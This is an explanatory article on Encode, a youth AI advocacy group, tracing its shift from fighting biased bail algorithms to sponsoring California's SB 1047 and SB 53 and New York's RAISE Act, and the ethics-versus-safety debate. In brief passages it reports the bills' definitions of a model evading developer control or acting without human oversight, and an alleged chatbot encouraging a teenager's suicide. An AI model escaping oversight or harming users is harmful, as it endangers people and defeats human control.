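# Youth-led groups that link AI justice and catastrophic risk in state AI bills

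## The groups, the bills and the divide between AI ethics and AI safety

Encode is a youth-led American organisation that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence (AI). A 15-year-old founded it in 2020, under the name Encode Justice, to oppose biased algorithms in criminal justice. In 2024 and 2025 it formally sponsored two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, and campaigned for a similar bill in New York, the RAISE Act. The three bills are meant to reduce the chance that the most capable AI models will help someone build a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks or escape their developers' control, and none of them deals with courts or bias.

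That path is odd because people who work on biased algorithms and people who worry about an AI catastrophe have mostly belonged to separate communities, and since 2023 they have argued in public about which problem deserves attention. Encode began in the first community and later put its name to bills that came out of the second. Its priorities may have changed, or it may never have accepted that anyone had to choose between the two problems. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the communities disagreed about and what a "sponsor" of a bill does.

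### Present harms, catastrophic risk and the people who study them

Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as biased bail decisions, sexual deepfakes, disinformation, surveillance and lost work. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes or enables mass death or very large damage. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that law counts a risk as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York initially set a slightly different threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that passed in June 2025, defined a "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages.

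In 2026 they adopted California's figures. The amended text, which the New York State Senate published, covers a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
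- evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The amended New York law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. SB 1047 combined a computing threshold with a training cost above $100 million (Kohler, 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). The bills chiefly require companies that train such models to have a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would also have required a yearly audit by an outside body to check whether the developer follows its plan.

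An algorithm that scores defendants before a bail hearing is far smaller than a frontier model, and a judge who relies on it to detain the wrong person has not caused a catastrophe in any of these senses. The bills' definitions therefore exclude the harm that Encode set out to fight in 2020. The clearest exception to the bills' narrow focus is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that appears in both California bills and would widen access to the computing power AI research needs. Most of the argument that present harms and catastrophic risk belong together has to come from outside the legal text.

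AI ethics is the research and advocacy community concerned mainly with present harms, discrimination and corporate power. AI safety is the community concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, called the difference "mostly one of emphasis", since both communities want AI to turn out well for society. Activists, including Encode, also use the term AI justice for the view that AI policy should protect people, especially disadvantaged people, from unfair treatment by AI and its owners.

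The labels are disputed too. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay on the split, points out that if "safety" means only preventing human extinction, then discrimination is by implication not a safety issue for the people who suffer it. "Ethics" is not much better as a name for one side, because some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI focus mainly on the far future. Häggström would drop the older terms, "near-term" and "long-term" issues, because many leading experts think the supposedly long-term event, AI that rivals humanity for control, could arrive this decade.

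### The quarrel over the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They argued that society had paused other technologies "with potentially catastrophic effects" and could do so again. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders, including Elon Musk, signed at the start, and the total later passed 30,000.

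The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, and the paper's authors were among the first to object. Fortune (2023) recalled that the paper had contributed to Google's decision to fire one of them, Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead its AI ethics work. Another, the linguist Emily Bender, thought the letter fed the hype around AI even though it was presented as a warning about the dangers. Margaret Mitchell, who had also overseen ethical AI research at Google, complained that it took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Mitchell added that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which carried Mitchell's remarks, noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

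Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major then replied together in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the website of DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. In its opening summary, they wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations, so regulators should work on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. The four supported regulating AI developers and agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They objected that talk of imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these recommendations.

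A second public statement followed on 30 May, a single sentence that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those signatures are unlikely to have reassured critics who already suspected that talk of extinction served the companies. According to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI*, such talk might help firms shape regulation and recruit staff, and might encourage investment by making the technology sound immensely powerful.

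By the end of that year, each camp had grievances against the other. People in AI ethics said that safety advocates belittled their expertise and drew away money and students. Some had lost jobs for raising their concerns, several of them at companies that later invested heavily in AI safety research. People in AI safety said that ethicists answered them with insults such as "fearmongering" instead of arguments, and that anyone who raised the possibility of uncontrollable AI risked ridicule and a damaged career. The underlying disagreement was factual. Safety researchers generally thought that, if development continued, someone would eventually build autonomous systems that people could not control. Ethics researchers generally thought the chance of this was negligible in the foreseeable future, if it was possible at all.

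Much of the rest follows from that one question. Meredith Whittaker, an ethicist whom Häggström quotes, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If Whittaker is right, every hour that a legislator spends on it is an hour lost. Someone who believes in the risk has no matching reason to dismiss present harms, and this may be why Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. (Häggström's own sympathies are mostly with AI safety, and the essay says so.)

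Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention away from present harms is a separate question that can be measured. If the supply of attention is fixed, a gain for AI safety is a loss for AI ethics. But alarm about catastrophe could also make the public take AI more seriously in general, including its present harms. Häggström reports two early studies, and both suggest this second effect. Grunewald tracked several indicators of attention and funding after the spring of 2023 and found that AI ethics had gained substantially by the end of the year. Friedrich ran an experiment in which people who first read about safety concerns showed more support for tackling ethics problems. The release of GPT-4 and the general excitement about chatbots make the first result harder to interpret, and Häggström treats neither as conclusive.

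Neither study settles the matter for a state legislature, where senators can carry and committees can hear only a limited number of bills. The argument came up in California over SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from the state, objected that the bill addressed "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks" and named misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes among the problems that deserved priority. Kohler reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered that other bills dealt with many of these problems. His answer works only if those bills also pass.

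The two communities did agree that technology companies did not take responsibility seriously, and both blamed competitive pressure and weak accountability. The four *Stochastic Parrots* authors had asked for transparency and accountability, and those two words head two of the five points in the summary of SB 53 from Governor Newsom's office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The match is closer in wording than in content, since the law's disclosure requirements mainly concern catastrophic risk. Still, it left room for an organisation that belonged to both communities. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* borrows a term from the study of political conflict, "surprising validators", for people whose mixed positions help hostile groups understand each other. A group that had campaigned against biased algorithms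 and now backed a catastrophic-risk bill was well placed to play that role, provided that the ethics community still regarded it as one of its own.

### Authors and sponsors

In Congress, the sponsor of a bill is the legislator whose name is on it. In California, according to the State Assembly's *Glossary of Legislative Terms*, the member who introduces a bill is its author, and other members who add their names are coauthors. The sponsor is whoever "developed a piece of legislation and advocates its passage", and can be a private individual or a group. If a bill has several sponsors, people call each of them a co-sponsor.

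A sponsor may bring the legislator an idea or a complete text. Either way, the Office of Legislative Counsel, the legislature's legal staff, drafts the bill. According to the Sacramento lobbyist Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, the legislator's staff then prepare the committee papers, gather supporters, deal with opponents and answer the press. The sponsor shares much of this work. LeBov and Micheli (2023), in *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, warn fellow lobbyists that they and their clients will have to work as an extension of the legislator's office. A labour federation official told KQED that sponsoring a bill meant working closely with the legislator and mounting a public campaign, while the legislative director of a taxpayers' association said "we take ownership". KQED found no clear threshold for how much work makes a group a sponsor.

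A sponsor cannot introduce, amend or vote on a bill. Only legislators can, so a bill's author can trade away a provision that the sponsors wanted. Critics still complain that sponsors make all the decisions. Micheli thinks these critics misunderstand the process, but he is a lobbyist and may be biased. Outside sponsorship is common in California. The political scientist Mary Kroeger examined the state's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40% of the bills introduced, and more than 60% of those that became law, had an outside sponsor. Sponsored bills passed more often than similar unsponsored ones, though this may be because groups are good at picking bills that will pass. State law does not require legislators to name outside sponsors, but by strong custom they do.

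New York has no such custom. As in California, an outside group that wants a law must find a legislator to introduce it, a search that Kellogg's *The New York State Legislature* (2011) describes. In New York that legislator is called the sponsor, and the bill doesn't have much chance without a counterpart sponsor in the other house. Under the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Rules*, only members may join as multi-sponsors, and the member who introduced the bill keeps exclusive control of it. The RAISE Act lists thirteen state senators at its head and no organisations. The "co-sponsor" mentioned in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) is Senator Andrew Gounardes.

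In practice, then, the states differ mainly in record-keeping. An outside group can supply the idea for a bill, or even a draft, in either state, but only California normally names the group in its official papers. Encode's absence from the New York bill therefore doesn't indicate how much it did there.

### Who sponsored which bill

| Bill | State | Legislators who carried it | Organisational sponsors | Purpose | Outcome |
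|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | Sen. Scott Wiener (author) | Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Economic Security California Action; Encode Justice | Make developers take precautions against catastrophic harm from frontier models | Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| SB 53 | California | Sen. Scott Wiener (author) | Economic Security California Action; Encode; Secure AI Project | Make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 |
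| RAISE Act | New York | Sen. Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores (sponsors) | None; the role does not exist | Much the same as SB 53, with a new state office to enforce it | Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 |

The California entries come from the legislature's own documents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the three co-sponsors of SB 1047 in its analysis, and Wiener's press release, on the California State Senate website, listed them separately from the bill's coauthors, Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern. For SB 53, the final Senate floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) lists the three organisations under "Source". It uses the name "Encode" for the youth group, while the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee still used "Encode Justice" for the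 same organisation that September. The New York dates come from the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) and, for the amendment, from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Encode was one of three sponsors of each California bill, and the only youth group among them. Any other youth group that backed SB 1047 or SB 53 did so as a supporter, and no youth group formally co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Encode's co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the non-profit that published the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that works on economic inequality. The latter's director, Teri Olle, argued for SB 1047 as a way to hold "Big Tech accountable for their outsized influence and unchecked power". She was defending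 a catastrophic-risk bill in terms that many critics of the pause letter might have used.

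## How Encode's aims and language changed, 2020 to 2026

Sneha Revanur, a teenager from San Jose, founded Encode Justice in the summer of 2020 to get Californians to vote against Proposition 25, a ballot measure that would have made courts use algorithms to help decide whom to release before trial. By 2026 the group was warning about bioweapons and AI that escapes human control, and the word "justice" no longer appeared in its name or on its homepage. Its publications from the years in between show when most of the change happened.

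### The campaign against Proposition 25

California lets most people awaiting trial leave jail if they post bail, money they generally get back when they appear in court. Those who can't afford bail can pay a bail agent a nonrefundable fee, typically up to 10% of the bail amount. Those who can't afford the fee generally stay in jail. In 2018 Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 10, a law to end this system. The bail industry forced a referendum, Proposition 25, which put the law on hold until the November 2020 vote. A yes vote meant letting the law take effect.

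*Proposition 25* (2020), by the California Legislative Analyst's Office, describes the system that would replace bail. Jails would have to release most people accused of misdemeanours within 12 hours. Staff would have 36 hours to assess people accused of felonies, and some accused of misdemeanours, using a tool that adds up points for traits that research has linked to new crimes or missed court dates. One such tool gives extra points to anyone under 22. People with low totals would generally go home, people with high totals would stay in jail until arraignment (the first court hearing), and each court would make its own rules for those in the middle. At arraignment, a judge would release most people, unless the prosecutor won a hearing to detain them.

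Civil rights critics objected that these points would reproduce the bias of the policing behind them. If the police arrest Black people more often, Black defendants will tend to have longer records and higher scores, even if a tool doesn't use race as an input. Human Rights Watch, in *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020), predicted more pretrial detention, partly because the law also gave judges very wide discretion. Alice Huffman, president of the state NAACP, warned in the official voter guide (California Secretary of State, *Prop 25*) that the new system would discriminate even more against Black and Latino Californians than the old one. Supporters replied in the same guide that judges, not algorithms, would make the decisions, and that about 46,000 people were in jail awaiting trial or sentencing because they could not afford bail.

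The reply about judges was only partly right, because a high score could keep someone in jail before arraignment without a judge reviewing the case. The point about poverty is stronger. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the jail population to fall, so voters worried about unfair detention had to weigh a biased tool against a bail system that already jailed people because they couldn't afford bail.

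Revanur had come to the subject through a 2016 ProPublica investigation. She was struck that one such algorithm labelled Black defendants as likely future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white ones, Metz reported for CNN in *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*. With 15 other teenage volunteers, most of whom she knew from school, she organised town halls, wrote opinion pieces, and called and texted voters. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 25* (2020) described a bitter fight over the 2018 law, in which the bail industry, defence lawyers and some civil liberties advocates opposed Democratic leaders. Some activist groups, including Color of Change, backed a smaller "no" campaign that took no money from the bail industry, according to KPFA's *Reform groups and prison abolitionists diverge on California’s Prop 25*.

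About 56% of voters rejected the measure, according to the privacy group EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). Encode Justice later wrote that it had helped defeat the measure by a 13% margin. The margin is right, but nobody can say how many of the 16.6 million votes the teenagers influenced, especially since the bail industry also campaigned against it. The vote stopped the state from requiring risk tools everywhere, but courts in 49 of California's 58 counties were already using them, according to the digital-rights group EFF. The vote also left cash bail in place.

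Metz added that risk assessment software of this kind was not known to use AI. Encode Justice became an AI organisation only after the vote, when Revanur decided that the ballot measure was part of "a twenty-first-century civil rights challenge". In 2021 its members were campaigning against facial recognition in schools with the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, and planning a project with the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded to expose harm from AI. Revanur told The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* that her generation had risen up over climate and guns but not yet over "algorithmic justice". On an early personal website, she listed the group's targets as bias, discrimination and surveillance. These are all AI ethics concerns rather than concerns about mass death or loss of control.

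### Revanur's change of mind

Revanur described how her views changed in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice on working on global problems. She said that in 2020 she already thought AI was getting too little political attention, because society would hand more and more decisions over to it. Her main example was criminal justice. But she expected the damage to come from weak systems that people would overrate and defer to even when they were biased or unreliable. She now fears instead that people underrate what AI can do and fail to prepare for it.

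She had been, in her words, a "capabilities sceptic", and friends who knew about her advocacy had tried to change her mind with little success. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year of college, and using language models every day left her feeling "humbled by how wrong and how dismissive" she had been. She concluded that she would have to tolerate much more extrapolation than felt comfortable to avoid being surprised again.

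Revanur had changed her mind on roughly the same factual question that divided the two communities in 2023, whether anyone is likely to build systems that people cannot control. A chatbot that writes good emails is weak evidence on that question, and she did not present it as proof, but it showed her that her own forecasts of AI progress had been too low. Someone who had forecast rapid progress all along would have had less reason to change their mind, and someone who thinks language models are a dead end might still be unconvinced.

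She was still worried about delegation in 2026. In 2020 her concern was a court that trusted a crude points table, and now it was a society that might give powerful systems authority it could not take back. The obvious remedy for software that isn't good enough for a courtroom is to keep it out, but if the danger is that software is too capable, the remedy is to regulate the company that trains it, as SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act set out to do.

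This account may not be fully reliable. Revanur gave it from memory more than three years after the event, to an interviewer who had asked specifically how she came round to existential risk. Later in the same conversation she gave more credit to deliberate reflection, saying that she had recognised catastrophic risk only by stepping back from advocacy to ask whether she was wrong. The two versions are compatible. A news profile from the time, which Encode Justice excerpted on its website, offers some support. It describes Revanur, in her freshman year, noticing that her friends now used ChatGPT for everything from emails to professors to breakup texts. The profile confirms that the technology made an impression on her, but not that it changed her views about catastrophe.

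The organisation's own history from 2024 fits less well. In it, Encode Justice wrote that after the 2020 vote its members decided to expand and take on other problems, "including surveillance, disinformation, democratic erosion, and potential catastrophic risk". This suggests that catastrophic risk was on the list from the start. If Revanur's later account is right, she, the founder, still dismissed the idea then and for about two more years. Her interview is more believable here because it is less flattering and agrees with everything the group published in 2021.

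The old language lasted for a while after ChatGPT's release. *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*, a profile in her college newspaper, The Williams Record, described the group as fighting for human rights and justice. The profile appeared before the group's joint letter with the Future of Life Institute. The group had just written to Congress and the White House to demand that young people have a part in making AI "fair and ethical".

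### One licence, two kinds of test

On 25 October 2023, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute put both concerns into a single proposal, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), an open letter to eight members of Congress, including Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The choice of partner was significant because the institute's pause letter had drawn objections from researchers whose concerns were close to those of Encode Justice's partners in 2021.

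The two organisations asked for a tiered federal licensing system, similar to one Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. It would cover general-purpose AI and narrow AI in high-risk uses, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would test for bias, discrimination and manipulation of behaviour, as well as for loss of control and help in making weapons of mass destruction. The regulator could not approve an advanced system until its developer had shown that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks.

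The developer would thus bear the burden of proof for both kinds of harm. A frontier model that gave no help to bioweapon makers but discriminated badly in the evaluators' tests could be refused a licence. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not join the two concerns as tightly. The narrow tier would presumably also have covered the kind of tool at issue in Proposition 25, if a court's use of it counted as high-risk. That would have been a softer position than the one Encode Justice took in 2020, because a licensing system allows the tools that pass.

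The letter was short, and its authors left the hard parts open. They gave no measure of how much bias is too much, or of how a developer could demonstrate that a model will stay under control. They did add three recommendations:

- a federal oversight body, which they compared to the agency that regulates road safety;
- American leadership in setting international standards, with China and the countries of the Global South at the table;
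- a policy process in which industry does not dominate and civil society has a larger voice.

Congress did not adopt the scheme, but Encode Justice went on using the letter's reasoning. The letter called AI governance "not zero-sum" and told lawmakers to reject the "false choice" between documented harms and potential catastrophes. The next section examines whether that reasoning holds. Encode Justice, by then a movement of nearly 900 young people, promised to confront the prospect of catastrophic AI without abandoning its "unfinished efforts" against existing harms. This promise is the clearest evidence that the group saw itself as adding a cause rather than replacing one.

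### The AI 2030 agenda

Encode Justice published its whole programme on 16 May 2024, days before an AI safety summit in Seoul. *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) contains 22 calls to action for governments and companies to complete by 2030, in five parts that range from trust and human connection to international cooperation. Its five authors were all 22 or younger. The table sorts the calls by the kind of harm they mainly address.

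| Part of the agenda | Calls | Present harms | Catastrophic risk | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and human connection | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rights and freedoms | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Economic future | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| International cooperation | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The economic calls, which include a global retraining fund and a willingness to consider a universal basic income, are partly about job losses that had not happened yet. A treaty against fully autonomous weapons counts under "both" because armies were already using semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, and Revanur and colleagues also feared weapons of mass destruction. The remaining weapons call, for investment in AI that helps keep the peace, isn't about harm from AI. Present harms would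 still fill most of the agenda if two or three items were moved.

Many of the 17 calls are specific, such as those for clear labels on AI-generated political advertising, limits on sexual deepfakes and a right to opt out of chatbots built into other products. The four calls on rights are the closest to the 2020 campaign. The main one is for public impact assessments of systems that affect people's rights, together with independent audits of fairness by race, gender and income. Revanur and colleagues also went beyond fairness, with an argument that would have been a good one against Proposition 25. They argued that even a technically unbiased system can do harm if the police use it in neighbourhoods they already overpolice, so the question is where and on whom society uses AI at all.

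Only two calls fall under catastrophic risk, but they are much larger in scope. The first is for a global authority that would set safety standards, limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and track large-scale computing hardware. The second is for national governments to track the training of the largest models, require evaluations of the most advanced ones and make negligent developers liable. It is the closest call in the agenda to SB 1047, which Encode Justice was co-sponsoring that year. A proposed research institute, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, falls under "both" because its scientists would work to make AI fairer and easier to control.

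The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of their relative weight. In an interview that Encode republished, Revanur named the global authority as one of the central demands and acknowledged that it would take years and meet international resistance. Adam Billen, a co-author, thought watermarks for AI-generated content were closer to being achieved. Asked what worried young people most, he began with deepfakes and disinformation, because anyone who used social media was already encountering them. So the demands that were easier to achieve, and those most likely to appeal to young people, were mostly about present harms, while the most ambitious one was about catastrophic risk.

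The signatories came from both communities. They included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who warn about loss of control, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised the pause letter a year before, also signed, as did the economist Daron Acemoglu, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Maya Wiley, who leads a large coalition of American civil rights groups. About a day after the launch, a post titled *AI 2030* on the discussion site GreaterWrong put the total at more than 300. In the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until that month, said she liked the combination of "inclusivity and safety". The signatures don't show which of the 22 demands persuaded each person to sign, and signing didn't commit anyone to a particular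 bill.

### From Encode Justice to Encode

The group shortened its name in the autumn of 2024. On 29 September, the sponsors' joint statement on the veto of SB 1047, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), still used "Encode Justice", as did Senator Wiener's release on the California State Senate website. By 24 October the group had issued a release as "Encode", according to the archive with its *Petition Urging House to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes*. The petition release, from later that autumn, still has a closing paragraph headed "About Encode Justice", which begins with "Encode" and then returns to the old name. By July 2025 the group was also calling itself "Encode AI".

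No public explanation has turned up for the name change from Encode Justice to Encode. The releases from those months don't mention it, and it did not come up in the 2026 interview. This is a little surprising, because the old website had called Encode Justice "more than just a name" and "a guiding philosophy", namely that people must "encode justice and safety into the technologies we build".

Encode continued to work on present harms under its new name. In the release of 24 October, it responded to the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old whose mother alleged in a lawsuit that a chatbot from the company Character.AI had encouraged his suicide. In December the group led a coalition of more than 30 organisations that urged the House of Representatives to pass two bills against sexual deepfakes.

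The change in Encode's aims shows more clearly in the standard paragraph at the end of each release than in its name. In June 2024, EFF's *Encode Justice NC* (2024) still introduced the group as a youth movement for "safe, equitable AI". The October release described it as a youth movement for "safe and responsible" AI. A December release on nuclear weapons, also on Encode's website, presented the organisation as a voice on "responsible AI development and national security" that promoted American technological leadership. On 29 December, when it asked a court to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, Encode (2024) said it supported "bipartisan policies" and maintaining "American dominance in artificial intelligence".

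Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November, between the October release and the December ones. An organisation that wanted Republican votes in Congress had good reason to speak of national security instead of equity, which may explain the December wording. Encode had already dropped "Justice" and "equitable" before the election, so the result can't explain those changes, although the group may have been preparing for either outcome. Encode continued to raise safety concerns after its vocabulary changed. After the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, it said it was "deeply alarmed" that safety risks were missing from the final agreement.

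### Four texts side by side

Comparing four texts makes the shift in Encode's vocabulary easier to see. The earliest is a notice for a talk at Boston's Museum of Science (ArtsBoston, 2022), which includes the group's description of itself from its first period. The others are Encode's 2024 website, its press release of 9 July 2025 welcoming amendments to SB 53 (Encode, 2025), and its 2026 homepage.

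| Text | Justice | Safety | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event notice, February 2022 | "Human rights, accountability, and justice under AI"; "algorithmic justice"; bias | None | None |
| Website, 2024 | "Justice and safety"; "safe, equitable AI"; algorithmic bias | "Justice and safety"; loss of human control; "catastrophic" threats | "Innovations" in education and medicine |
| SB 53 release, July 2025 | None | Safety and security practices; safety incidents | "Major tech innovations"; "AI innovation and safety" |
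| Homepage, 2026 | None | Bioweapons; escape from human control; AI safety laws | Only in the title of a linked press release |

In 2024 Encode Justice rejected a "false choice" between current harms and emerging threats. In July 2025 its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Californians "do not need to choose between AI innovation and safety". Both statements reject a trade-off, but the second mentions innovation in place of current harms. The audience had presumably changed too, from activists and researchers who were quarrelling with each other to a governor who had just vetoed one AI bill and might worry about the technology industry. The July 2025 release never uses the word "catastrophic", although the bill is about catastrophic risk. Revanur called it a product of "common-sense consensus", and the strongest warnings in the release came from quotes by two outside scientists, Bengio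 and Geoffrey Hinton.

By 2026 Encode's wording was blunt again. Its homepage mission statement warns that AI can "enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty, and even entirely escape human control". Two of these dangers are catastrophic, and the other two are present harms, which Encode still includes. The statement no longer mentions race, bias, discrimination or the courts. Encode now promises to make AI work "for the American people", whereas the event notice referred to marginalised groups and the 2024 website to young people on every inhabited continent. Encode also describes itself as "a small advocacy team", which reflects a move from student volunteers to professional staff.

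The comparison rests on only four texts, and they are of different kinds. A museum audience, a prospective volunteer and a governor's adviser need to hear different things, and a release about safety frameworks has little reason to discuss bail. The comparison can't show what members believed or how they divided their time. It does show which words Encode chose when it introduced itself, and the closing paragraphs from late 2024 fit the same pattern. The loss of "justice" looks like a lasting choice, since the word is missing even from the 2026 homepage, where the group could discuss any AI issue and wasn't promoting a particular bill.

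That homepage also lists eight recent wins, which offer a check that depends less on wording. Three are the state laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois, and others concern nuclear weapons, the control of OpenAI and research on making AI systems reliable and understandable. Only the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made publishing deepfake pornography a crime, deals directly with a present harm. The last win, the defeat of a federal ban on state AI laws, protected state AI laws of every kind. None of the eight is about biased algorithms, although four of the 22 calls in *AI 2030* were, and Revanur had described that agenda as a to-do list for her own organisation. Encode may have worked on bias with less success, since a list of wins leaves out failed efforts.

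In 2026, Revanur still wanted to address catastrophic risk and nearer problems together. She told 80,000 Hours that Encode was looking for political candidates who would be champions on catastrophic risk and also had ambitious plans for nearer problems, such as job loss and children's safety. She had found this combination to be rare.

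## The arguments that join present harms to catastrophic risk

Encode's leaders gave six main reasons for treating present harms and catastrophic risk together. They rarely set out these reasons formally, and one opinion piece may contain several, so the premises given here are reconstructions. If correct, some would show only that a person can consistently work on both problems, while others would support the much stronger claim that work on one also helps with the other.

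*Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter that Encode Justice published in August 2024, is the fullest statement of the first two arguments. Sunny Gandhi, then the group's vice-president for political affairs, wrote it to nine Democrats who had opposed SB 1047. Eight were members of Congress from California who had asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. The ninth was Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who had published her own statement against it the week before the letter.

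### No trade-off

The members of Congress wanted laws on immediate risks such as deepfakes and misinformation. Gandhi agreed that the country needed them and conceded that SB 1047 did nothing about either problem. But Gandhi called the choice between short-term and long-term risk a "false dichotomy" and asked for a "both/and" approach. The argument is roughly this:

1. Present harms and catastrophic risk are both serious enough to justify new laws.
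2. Passing laws against one does not stop lawmakers from passing laws against the other.
3. Therefore lawmakers should pass both.

Gandhi's concession means that Encode Justice linked the two concerns through its other work, not through SB 1047. Gandhi listed the group's work on sexual deepfakes, civil liberties and AI in warfare, which a legislator would not have learned about from the bill alone.

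The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A legislature can legally pass both kinds of bill, but the critics' point was that something lawmakers need is in short supply. The editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, wanted regulation to be based on research into real harms, such as wrongful arrests and housing discrimination. The scarce resource could be public attention, legislative time or political capital, and the evidence differs for each.

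### Public attention: the Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe draws the public's attention away from present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

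In each experiment, people in three main treatment groups read five news headlines with short opening texts, while a control group saw no headlines. The headlines were about AI catastrophe in one group, AI's immediate harms in another and its benefits in the third. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone constant. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, those who have just read about it should rate these harms lower.

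The table shows the estimated effect of the catastrophe headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests, and a dash means Hoes and Gilardi reported no such effect for that study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
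| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Most of the effects on concern about immediate harms were small and positive, so reading about catastrophe may have made people slightly more worried about AI in general. Critics would predict the −0.42 in the second study, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in the third study also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The paper's title is a little too firm for such mixed results, but they give the distraction theory little support.

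The experiments are weaker evidence about legislators. Participants read five headlines once, which is a poor substitute for years of news coverage. They could also rate every harm highly, whereas a committee chair with limited time has to put one bill ahead of another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, likewise argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'", a reasonable view that a survey of this kind can't establish.

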